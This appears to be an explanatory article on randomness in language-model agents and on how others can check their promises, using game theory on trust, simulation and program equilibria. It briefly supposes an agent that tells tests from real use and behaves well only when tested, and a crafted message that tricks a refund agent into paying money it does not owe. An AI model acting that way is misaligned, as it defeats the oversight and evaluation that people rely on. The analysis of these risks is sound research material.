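# Stochastic Sampling and Verifiable Commitments in AI Agents

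## How AI agents choose, and what makes a commitment checkable

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose a series of actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund, in pursuit of a goal. Most agents choose partly at random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software around the model draws one. This is called stochastic sampling. Firms have begun to let agents make decisions that affect others, and these decisions often involve promises, such as holding a price or leaving a shared resource alone. Randomness makes it harder for the other side to check that an agent kept its promise. But it can also protect the agent from an opponent who would profit from knowing its next move, and some useful promises are promises to randomise. So it is not obvious whether agents that make commitments should be deterministic, that is,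 always do the same thing in exactly the same situation.

### From scores to an action

In *The Token Not Taken* (2026), Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent deciding how to handle a customer's message about a refund. The agent can look up the order, pass the case to a human, ask a question or deny the request. Its language model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The paper's simplified example has four tokens, one per action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0.

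These scores do not add up to one, and one of them is negative, so the software must convert them to probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Looking up the order gets 12.18 out of 19.13, or 64%. Escalation gets 20%, the question 14% and denial 2%.

Temperature is the setting that spreads out or concentrates these probabilities. The software divides every score by the temperature before it does anything else. With only two actions, whose scores are a and b, the probability of the first at temperature T is

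1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)),

so only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose the software keeps the two likeliest actions and drops the others (a common practice, called top-k sampling). The gap is then 1.15, and the probabilities come out as follows.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate to a human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the token with the highest score. If the model scores two actions unequally, raising the temperature brings their probabilities closer together, but no temperature will make the agent choose each exactly half the time.

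*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the next step, the draw, as throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the probabilities. The dart's position is a number between 0 and 1, usually produced by a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. With the same scores and the same draw of 0.70, the agent looks up the order at temperature 1, where the piece for that action runs from 0 to 0.76, but escalates at temperature 2, where that piece ends at 0.64.

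The software appends the chosen token to the text and the model scores the vocabulary again, until the text contains an instruction the software can carry out. The software carries it out, adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this makes a stray token matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, where it may change only a phrase. In an agent it can change which tool runs, what the tool returns and every later step that depends on the result.

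Operators who want a deterministic agent often cannot set its temperature to zero. According to the release notes on Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer requests a non-default temperature, and Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for the later Claude Fable 5.2. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 series does not let users control the temperature either. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting without an error but ignores it, according to documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), so an operator could believe in good faith that the agent had stopped sampling.

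### Four sources of variation

Two runs of an agent may differ even on the same request. Deliberate sampling is the most visible of four reasons, and a fixed seed removes none of the other three.

Numerical noise arises because computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. On a busy server, that order can depend on which other requests arrive at the same moment. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and the text after that point then differs. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

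Providers also change the model itself. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a work on planning software, lists silent updates among the reasons why identical requests to a commercial model can get different replies. Announced updates can also change replies. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says requests that don't specify how hard the model should think now run at medium effort, whereas the previous model ran them at high. Customers can ask for a fixed version, and *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) cites OpenAI's assurance that a "pinned model is stable". But a pinned version can still be retired. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires, and every request to it fails once it does. Claude Haiku 3 was retired on April 20, 2026. If an agent running on it had made a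 promise in March, an ordinary customer could not have re-run that agent in May to see what it would do.

The last source is the agent's surroundings, such as databases, web pages, the clock and other people. Some of this reaches the model through text that the user never sees. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on identical questions, changing only the date in the hidden instructions that precede the user's text. They checked that the multiple-choice questions did not depend on the date. Accuracy still differed between the best and worst dates of 2024 by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on school mathematics, with no pattern in which dates helped. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, they also found that the date affected accuracy somewhat more than the server's batch size or arithmetic precision did.

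Their check on GPT-5.1, a commercial model, is the most relevant to verifying an agent from outside. They ran it for a week at temperature zero with its reasoning switched off. Repeated runs on the same day got identical scores, but scores shifted from day to day, by up to 4 points on one test. Identical scores are weaker evidence than identical text, but most likely the model was deterministic and the provider was giving it a different date each day. An outsider who sent the same question on two days, without seeing the date, would have found the system inconsistent.

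The four sources are hard to tell apart, even for an agent's developers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that when an agent fails a test, its developers may be unable to tell whether the cause was a real defect, chance in sampling or a condition in the environment. This is even harder for someone who has only received a promise from the agent and has no access to its logs.

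### Deterministic, reproducible, predictable

People often use these three words interchangeably, but resolving much of the disagreement about agents and promises requires distinguishing them.

An agent is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. The state includes the random number generator's seed and how far the generator has advanced, so an agent can sample and still be deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal show this by induction. If two copies of a model have the same weights, text and seed, and run on hardware that does the arithmetic identically, they compute the same probabilities and receive the same draw, so they pick the same token. Their texts then still match, so the same argument applies to the next token.

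For someone else to reproduce an agent's result, they need the weights, the full text that the model received, the settings, the seed and suitable hardware. A company may be able to do this when its customers cannot. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) separates measuring whether today's agent gives a stable answer when someone repeats the question from measuring whether it gives the answer on record from an earlier date. An agent can be stable today and still fail to reproduce what it did before an update, and a dispute over a promise will usually be about the earlier action.

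*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each reply from the language model. During replay (running a recorded input again to see whether it yields the recorded output), the system fetches the stored reply instead of calling the model, so everything that followed from the reply comes out exactly as before. This is good evidence about the software around the model, but no evidence that the model would give the same reply again. An operator can also promise less than an exact match. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that operators declare one of three levels for each agent: full reproducibility, a match above some threshold, or no guarantee. For agents that write prose, it sets the threshold as low as 10% of characters, because a second run tends to paraphrase the first.

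A deterministic agent may be quite unpredictable, because predictability depends on what others can know before the agent acts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a version of the cryptographic definition of a pseudo-random generator: a function that stretches a short seed into a longer output that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness more than a negligible fraction of the time. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) stresses that anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can compute every draw in advance. Without the seed, people should only be able to guess. So if an agent's owner keeps the seed secret until the agent has acted and then publishes it, other people may be able to reproduce a choice they could not have predicted.

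Determinism, reproducibility and predictability don't by themselves make an agent trustworthy, because an agent that always breaks its word can have all three.

### Pure and mixed strategies

Matching pennies is game theory's standard example of why someone would want to be unpredictable. Two players each lay down a coin at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins a dollar from the other if both coins show the same side, and loses a dollar if they differ.

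| Matcher's winnings | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

A pure strategy names one action for each situation, such as "always show heads". A mixed strategy chooses among the actions with stated probabilities. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent does so with probability q, the matcher's average winnings per round are (2p − 1)(2q − 1). At p = ½ the first factor is zero, so the matcher breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. At any other value, an opponent who has learned p can profit. If the support agent from above plays as the matcher, with its two actions standing for heads and tails, it shows heads 76% of the time at temperature 1, and an opponent who always shows tails wins an average of 52 cents a round. At temperature 2 the agent's average loss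 is 28 cents. At temperature zero it always shows heads, so it loses the whole dollar every round.

When both players mix evenly, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the game is in a Nash equilibrium. The even split is specific to this symmetrical version. Suppose a match on heads pays the matcher three dollars, with the extra two coming from a third party. In equilibrium the matcher still mixes evenly, but the opponent now shows heads only one time in three, the rate at which the matcher gains nothing by favouring either side. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment with lopsided games like this one, therefore splits the task in two. A player has to find the right probabilities, which depend on the other side's incentives and not on its own, and then make choices that follow them.

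The matcher is protected because the opponent doesn't know its next move. Either a coin toss or a deterministic generator with a secret seed keeps the move unknown.

### Promises that others can check

A commitment is a promise that the speaker has some reason to keep, whether internal (a disposition to keep promises) or external (a penalty, a reputation). Cheap talk may be worded identically, but the speaker can make and break it without consequence. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models announce their moves before playing repeated games. They found that some models treated the announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and that this mismatch produced gaps in winnings from the first round.

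Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a commitment ex post verifiable if the other players or an outside observer can detect a breach by watching what happens in the game. Many commitments meet this definition. The simplest example is a promise never to take a certain action, because taking it even once reveals the breach. Courts and reputation can enforce such commitments without any insight into how the promiser thinks, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld suspect that nearly all outside enforcement requires ex post verifiability.

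A promise to randomise fits the definition badly. Suppose a purchasing agent promises its firm's insurer that it will inspect half of all deliveries, picked at random so that suppliers can't predict which ones. A delivery arrives and the agent accepts it without inspecting it. An honest agent would do that half the time and an agent that never inspects would do it every time, so the skipped inspection doubles the odds that the agent is cheating but doesn't prove it.

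A longer record helps, but small deviations take many deliveries to detect. An honest agent will skip ten deliveries in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so blatant cheating is soon detectable. Over 100 deliveries, an honest agent's share typically strays from one half by about five percentage points, so a share of 40% is suspicious but not conclusive. To raise the same suspicion against an agent that inspects 49%, the insurer would need about 10,000 deliveries, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then. Even a share of exactly 50% doesn't show that the agent chooses at random. An agent that inspects every second delivery reaches that share, and any supplier who notices the pattern can exploit it.

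*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) illustrates the same limit with the records of a real agent that plays bargaining and persuasion games. The agent chooses most of its moves by fixed rules and some by chance. Replay reproduced 139,071 of 139,072 deterministic moves to the cent. For the 77,401 random moves the agent made as a seller, the audit reports only that it recommended the product 74.6% of the time. An auditor could compare that rate with a promised one, but could not tell from it whether any particular recommendation followed the random draw.

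Sauerberg and Oesterheld count a commitment to a mixed strategy as ex post verifiable. In their main example, two countries dispute a seaway, and one clause of their agreement calls for a lottery. Two times in three, the first country gets a result worth 8 to it and −1 to its rival. Otherwise the values are reversed, so the first country averages 5 and the second averages 2. A country that loses the lottery sees only one bad result and cannot tell whether the odds were as agreed. The countries therefore use a public source of randomness or cryptographic coin flipping, a procedure in which two parties who distrust each other produce a random result that neither controls. Each side can then check the action taken against the draw.

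There are broadly four answers to how agents should make commitments. One is to make them deterministic, so that a replay can test each act. Another is to let them randomise, for the protection it gives, and accept that others can check only their long-run rates. A third is to fix the random draw before the decision, for example by committing to a seed, which keeps the act unpredictable but allows a check afterwards. The fourth is to ignore how the agent decides and judge only what it does. These answers can be combined, and few authors hold strictly to one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's lottery combines randomness, a draw that neither side controls, and a test of conduct. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) says in its subtitle that deterministic inference "kills", but begins by calling reproducibility a bedrock requirement for many deployed systems. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded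 runs for testing an agent and investigating its failures, but add that this is no reason to run every agent that way in service.

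## The case for deterministic agents

Anyone who has a copy of a deterministic agent and its exact input can find out what it does by running it once. An arbitrator can do this after a dispute, a developer before release, and a business partner before signing an agreement. A single run of an agent that samples shows only one thing it might do, so people who rely on its promises have to estimate the rest.

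### Replay in disputes and in tests

Suppose a wholesaler promises retailers that its sales agent won't charge them more for being in a hurry. A retailer mentions that its shelves are empty, gets a quote 12% above last week's and complains. If the agent is deterministic and the wholesaler has kept the full input, an arbitrator can investigate the complaint by running the agent twice. The first run repeats the recorded input and should produce the same quote. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or something other than the declared agent set the price. The second run leaves out the remark about the shelves. If the quote falls, the remark seems to have raised the price.

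If the agent samples, the two quotes may differ by chance. The arbitrator then has to run each version many times and compare averages, and even a clear difference between the averages doesn't show why this retailer paid more. The wholesaler can always blame one bad quote on an unlucky draw. A deterministic agent removes that excuse, because any customer who sent the same input would have got the same quote.

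Determinism also makes tests more informative about later conduct. A deterministic agent needs only one test run per input, because it responds to that input the same way every time. If a stochastic agent breaks a promise with probability p each time it meets a certain input, it passes n test runs with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This probability is still 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean runs, developers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on that input is below about 3/n.

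Determinism greatly reduces the number of test runs needed when developers can list every input. If a refund agent receives a form with three fields, each with ten possible values, there are only 1,000 possible forms. Developers can learn what a deterministic agent will do with all of them in 1,000 runs. Showing that a sampling agent fails less than once in a thousand times on each form takes about 3,000 runs per form, or three million in all. The advantage shrinks for free text. Developers cannot list every message that customers might type, so they test a sample, and they know little more about how a deterministic agent will respond to the untested messages than about how any other agent will.

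### Why blockchains require identical results

Blockchains depend on replay. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep jointly although their owners don't trust each other. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, people can store programs that hold money and pay it out on stated conditions. In the standard design, every node that checks the ledger runs each transaction itself, in the same order. It then compares a short fingerprint of the resulting balances and data with the one that came with the new block of transactions, and rejects the block if they differ. If a program made a separate random choice on each node, it could pay Alice on some nodes and Bob on others, and the nodes couldn't agree on who had the money.

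Ethereum's designers therefore shut out most of the variation that affects language models. Programs calculate only with whole numbers, so machines can't round differently. They read the time from the block, not the computer's own clock. They can't open a web page, so someone has to put an outside fact into a transaction, where every node reads the same version. A program that needs a random number can take one from the block's data. The program is still deterministic in the sense used here, because every node gets the same number.

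A large language model takes too much computation for every blockchain node to run. But one party can run a program off the blockchain and post the result with a deposit, and others can re-run it and object. If two parties disagree, they compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through the half in dispute, and so on until a single step remains. The blockchain executes that step itself, and whoever got it wrong loses the deposit. Finding the disputed step in a computation of a billion steps takes about 30 comparisons. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, launched with a procedure of this kind in 2021. The procedure works only if any two honest runs agree at every step. If numerical noise made honest runs differ, the search would end at a step where nobody had cheated, and an honest party would lose a deposit.

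### Simulating an agent before trusting it

Replay can also help before anything goes wrong. Suppose a client is deciding whether to deal with an AI agent whose owner has set it up either to be honest or to cheat.

| Payoffs (client, owner) | Agent is honest | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Client trusts** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Client declines** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the client trusts the agent, the owner earns more by cheating than by dealing honestly. The client can work this out and declines, so both get nothing, although both would prefer an honest deal.

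Now suppose the client can pay 0.1 to simulate the agent, that is, to run a copy and see exactly what it will do. Some cheating remains, because if all agents were honest, clients would save the fee and trust blindly, and then owners would cheat. If the owner installs a cheating agent with probability x, a client who trusts blindly averages 1 − 3x. A client who simulates deals only with honest agents and averages (1 − x) − 0.1. The two are equal when x is 5%. If the client simulates with probability s, a cheating agent earns its owner 2(1 − s) on average and an honest one earns 1. These are equal when s is one half. So there is an equilibrium in which the agent cheats 5% of the time and the client simulates half the time. The client then averages 0.85 and the owner averages 1, instead of both getting nothing.

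The owner chooses at random which agent to install, but the installed agent is deterministic, so a client can run a copy to see what it will do. An agent that samples from a known seed would work just as well, as long as the client's copy gets the same random draws.

Lowering the simulation fee reduces cheating but doesn't increase simulation. At a fee of 0.02, the owner cheats only 1% of the time, but the client still simulates half the time, because at that rate the owner gains nothing by cheating more or less. This equilibrium exists for any fee below two thirds. The old equilibrium also remains, so simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the owner cheats at least 90% of the time, simulating isn't worth even a fee of 0.1, and the client declines without simulating.

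Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse a game of this kind. Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. An honest assistant earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split, and a dishonest one takes all $150,000. If simulating the assistant costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which it cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider all games in which both players would do better if the simulated player could bind itself to an action in advance. They prove that, leaving aside certain ties in payoffs, cheap enough simulation always adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

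### When a copy reveals only the odds

If the agent draws on randomness that the client can't reproduce, the client can learn at most the probability of each action, not which one the agent will take. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the other's move in advance can always win, but knowing that the other picks each move one time in three gives no advantage.

In the trust game, stochastic sampling makes simulation worthless. A client who knows that the agent cheats with probability x still trusts it as long as the client's expected payoff, 1 − 3x, is not negative, which holds up to x = 1/3. While the client trusts the agent, the owner earns 1 + x on average. The owner therefore prefers an agent that cheats one time in three, which would earn the owner 4/3 and leave the client with zero. If the agent cheats more often, the client declines and also gets zero. Either way, the client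 gains nothing from the 0.1 it paid to simulate the agent, so clients stop simulating. The owner then has no reason to limit cheating, and the client declines.

This is the theory's strongest argument for determinism, because the owner loses too. An owner gets nothing if it can't prove that its agent doesn't randomise, but would average 1 if it could.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem is general. If the simulated player sees the other's move before it acts, and never picks a response when another would be better for both players, then revealing its probabilities can't add an equilibrium that is better for both. The paper also identifies three situations in which learning the probabilities does help.

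In one case, the client can trust the agent partially. For example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and his robot will either share the profit or steal the money.

| Payoffs in $1,000s (Alice, Bob) | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot steals** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Bob can let the robot steal occasionally, but if it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches from full trust to partial trust and Bob earns less. At the 88% rate, full trust still earns Alice nearly $6,000 on average, which gives her a reason to pay for simulation. In the equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% robot and occasionally sends one that always steals, while Alice either simulates the robot or partially trusts it without simulating. If simulation costs $2,000, Bob sends the always-stealing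 robot 8% of the time and Alice nets about $3,400. In the simple trust game, her only alternative to trusting was to walk out, so Bob could push her earnings down to zero.

Learning the probabilities can also help when the players have to agree on which of several deals to attempt before the question of trust arises. It can be better than learning the actual choice when the agent has something to hide. Kovařík et al. (2023) give the example of two people who start a company together, after which one of them protects her profits with a four-letter password. If her partner could simulate her choice, he would steal the money, so she would refuse to start the company and both would lose. If he could learn only that she picks letters at random, the money would be safe.

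Their paper has other cases where exact simulation does harm. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, being simulated can never help a player. Simulation can even hurt the player who simulates. In one small game the simulator gets 2 without simulation, but free simulation creates an equilibrium in which it gets only 1, because the other player now chooses knowing that the simulator will adapt. Determinism therefore helps an agent most when its main problem is that others don't trust it.

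This all assumes that the copy is faithful. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party could hand over false source code or change the agent after sharing it, and that companies may want to keep their code secret. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real interaction, or it could behave well only in tests. They expect this to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. For such reasons, Sauerberg and Oesterheld think it is harder to achieve commitments that depend on seeing how an agent decides than commitments that others can check from its conduct.

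### Programs that read each other

In the cases so far, only one side could simulate the other, but when two AI agents interact, each may be able to read the other's program. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then acts on the player's behalf. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, presented here with the payoffs that Oesterheld later used.

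| Payoffs (row, column) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so ordinary players both defect and get 1. But suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both get 3, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. This is a program equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz proved that in any game, programs of this type can support any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

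But the two programs must match character for character. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that an extra space would be enough to break the arrangement. Looser checks on the text can be exploited. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's text for particular words, and he thought the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

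Running the opponent's program would be a more robust way to find out what it does. A natural rule is to simulate the opponent and copy its action. But if both programs follow this rule, the first runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on without end. Tennenholtz's programs always halt because they only compare text and contain no loops.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates without simulating its opponent with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability ε at each level. The chance of at least n nested simulations is (1 − ε)^n, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε at 10%, the average is nine, and the number reaches 50 about once in 200 games.

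Cooperation is stable if a player can't do better by submitting a program that defects against this one. In the game above, defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1, and losing the other side's cooperation always lowers it by 3. With probability 1 − ε, this program simulates the defector and defects in return, so the defector's expected loss is 3(1 − ε). Defecting therefore brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which means that ε can be as high as 2/3. A higher ε keeps the computation shorter but raises the average payoff of a program that always defects, which is 1 + 3ε.

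Two deterministic programs that follow the plain copying rule never finish, while two that toss a coin do. This is a weaker objection to determinism than it first appears, because the coin affects only the length of the computation. The innermost copy cooperates outright and every program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate with certainty.

Agents can also cooperate without any randomness. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used programs that cooperate if they can find a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with them. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that when two such programs meet, each finds its proof. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Oesterheld showed that these programs also cooperate with his own coin-tossing program.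 A stricter version, which does not cooperate with programs that cooperate unconditionally, cooperates with the coin-tossing program only if it allows its opponent to cooperate occasionally with a defector. If ε is 10% and the strict program requires proof that its opponent would defect against a pure defector at least 95% of the time, it finds no proof and defects. In practice, proofs are a poor fit for agents based on language models, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will output, whereas simulation only requires running the network.

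### What shared random numbers add

Oesterheld's remedy can fail with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is below one half, this average exceeds one, and the tree of simulations may grow forever.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one smaller than ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, but removes some numbers from the front of the sequence it gives the copies. This lowers their counts, so every branch ends. A program can't detect whether it is being simulated, because a shortened sequence looks like any other. The average running time can still be infinite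 because the same simulations recur on many branches, but storing each result for reuse makes it finite.

With shared random numbers, such programs can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets more than the others could limit it to. Without them, the programs cannot support some of these outcomes. Cooper and her co-authors illustrate this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets ten. A pirate who alone defects gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if two of them each hire a lawyer, everyone gets nine, whatever the third does, so the threat of the other two hiring lawyers should deter a pirate from defecting.

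If each program has only its own random numbers, it doesn't. The first pirate can submit a program that defects three times in four, designed so that each of the other two detects a defection only three times in four, independently of the other. Both then hire a lawyer in only nine cases out of 16, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces, more than he would get by cooperating. If the other two respond by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66. With shared random numbers, they would detect him at the same time and both hire a lawyer. Independent random numbers are enough in games like the prisoner's dilemma above, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action.

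In the version with shared numbers, the programs also have private ones. If a simulated program uses its private numbers, the simulator records its action as hidden, and the strategies that sustain cooperation punish hiding. Agents in Cooper and colleagues' account can therefore still use chance, provided other players can reproduce the draws. An agent that uses only such draws is deterministic if the shared sequence counts as part of its input.

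### Language models that read each other's code

Economists and computer scientists have begun to treat this as a practical possibility. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists ways AI agents may differ from people as players of games. The first is that they may be able to read each other's source code, which would allow new kinds of commitment. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system that decides on its donations, so that others can see how the system will respond to them.

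An agent could learn very little from reading another agent's neural network weights. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model write each player's strategy as ordinary code. The model read the opponent's code, wrote a response, and revised it based on its scores and on tests of whether the code ran properly. The method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (NeurIPS 2025), who tested language models in games with open source code, with having the idea first.

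These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about trust. Players in a coordination game want the same thing and have no reason to mislead each other, whereas an owner in the trust game has a strong incentive to show one program and run another. The method still suggests a compromise. A language model can sample freely while it writes a program, and the finished program can still be deterministic. If the promise covers only what the program does, others can read the program and replay it with little compute, without reproducing the model.

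### Two objections

Small changes of wording can flip a deterministic agent's decision, because at temperature zero it chooses the highest-scoring action, however small the lead. Suppose "pay the refund" scores 0.1 above "deny" with one phrasing of a request and 0.1 below it with another. The agent always pays customers who use the first phrasing and never pays those who use the second. At temperature 1, it would pay 52.5% of the first group and 47.5% of the second.

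This weakens the arbitrator's test in the wholesaler's case. Leaving out the remark about the empty shelves changes the wording as well as the facts, and the quote might also have fallen if the arbitrator had left out a remark about the weather. A careful arbitrator would also try several rewordings that keep the facts the same, and would blame the remark only if the quote changes with the urgency but not with rewording alone. Clients who simulate an agent face the same problem, because their results apply only to the exact input they tried, and the real input may contain text they can't see, such as the date.

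But sampling doesn't remove the near tie, which comes from the model's scores. If the operator promised to pay such refunds, a sampling agent breaks the promise with about half of all customers, whichever phrasing they use. A deterministic agent breaks it with everyone who uses the second phrasing, and one test of that phrasing reveals the problem. The agent's output doesn't show how close the decision was, but an operator can record the gap between the two highest scores and test more phrasings wherever the gap is small.

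The other objection is that an attack that works once will work every time. Suppose a certain message persuades a refund agent to pay $50 that it doesn't owe. If the agent samples and falls for the message one time in 20, a thousand attempts cost the operator about $2,500. If the agent is deterministic and falls for the message at all, the same attempts cost $50,000. Identical copies of the agent share the weakness, so one customer who posts the message online exposes them all. Anyone who has a copy to simulate the agent can also search for such messages in private.

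Sampling is a weak defence against a thief who can easily keep trying, since getting past the sampling agent takes only 20 attempts on average. Determinism also makes repairs easier to check. The operator can reproduce the theft from the log, change the agent and confirm with one run that the message no longer works. With the sampling agent, one clean run would be very weak evidence that the repair worked, because 95% of runs were clean before it. The operator would need about 60 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate had fallen below one in 20.

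Repairing a deterministic agent doesn't help if its weakness is predictability. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent can simulate the repaired agent as easily as the old one.

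## The case for letting agents randomise

In matching pennies, randomising only protects a player from loss. In other games, it can also make a promise worth more to the player who makes it. Identical agents may need random choices to avoid interfering with each other, and sampling often improves what a language model writes.

### When a mix is worth more than a fixed promise

In a leader-follower game, one player (the leader) commits to a plan, and the other (the follower) learns it before choosing. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses this example.

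| Payoffs (leader, follower) | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from Top than from Bottom, whatever the follower does. The follower does best by playing Left against Top and Right against Bottom. Without a commitment, the leader plays Top, the follower expects this and plays Left, and both get 1. Merely announcing Bottom wouldn't help the leader, because the follower knows that the leader would still get more from Top. But if the leader can bind itself to Bottom, the follower plays Right, and the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1.

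Now suppose the leader can bind itself to playing Top with probability p. The follower averages p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it plays Right if p is below one half. The leader then averages 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is 2.49 when p is 0.49. If p is exactly one half, the follower is indifferent, and the leader averages 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

This makes the follower worse off. It gets 1 if the leader commits to Bottom but only 0.5 if the leader commits to the even mix. The payoffs add up to 3 either way, so the mix only moves half a unit from the follower to the leader. If the two sides had to agree on what kind of agent the leader may use, the follower would ask for a deterministic one and the leader would object. Mixing does more harm in the trust game, where an owner who commits to cheating one time in three leaves the client with nothing.

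The case for letting an agent's owner randomise looks much stronger when the other side is an adversary rather than a customer. Suppose a security robot can watch only one of two doors. A burglar gains 1 by entering through the unwatched door, loses 2 if the robot is there, and gets zero by staying at home. If the robot commits to one door, the burglar uses the other. If it tosses a coin every night, the burglar loses 0.5 on average by breaking in, and so stays at home. No fixed plan can deter the burglar with only one robot. Conitzer notes that commitments of this kind already have direct uses in security, and random inspections rest on the same principle.

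The draw must also stay hidden until the follower has chosen. If the follower sees the result of the leader's coin toss first, they answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the leader averages only 1.5. A follower who can run an exact copy of the leader's agent, including its seed, also knows the draw in advance. Exact simulation made trust possible in the trust game, but here it removes the leader's entire gain from mixing.

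In any game, the best mix is worth at least as much to the leader as the best fixed action, because a fixed action is a mix with all the probability in one place. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that the leader's range of equilibrium payoffs is at least as high when the leader commits to a mix as when the same game is played without commitment, even if the players could otherwise coordinate through a shared random signal. Committing to a fixed action carries no such guarantee. In matching pennies, for example, a leader who commits to heads is sure to lose.

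The best mix is also easy to compute. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives an efficient method for two-player games. For each action the follower might take, the method finds the mix worth most to the leader among those that make that action a best reply. It then picks the best of these mixes. In the example, the best mix that leads the follower to play Left is Top every time, worth 1, and the best that leads it to play Right is the even split, worth 2.5. Conitzer points out that computer scientists know no comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium. An agent that can commit to a mix may therefore have an easier problem to solve than one that can't.

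### Ties between identical copies

Suppose two patients use copies of the same scheduling agent, and a clinic has two free appointments, at 9:00 and 10:00. If both agents request the same one, the clinic's system rejects both and asks them to try again. If the agents are deterministic and receive the same text, they make the same request on every attempt and never get an appointment. If each agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose a time, their requests differ half the time. They then need two attempts on average, and the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand.

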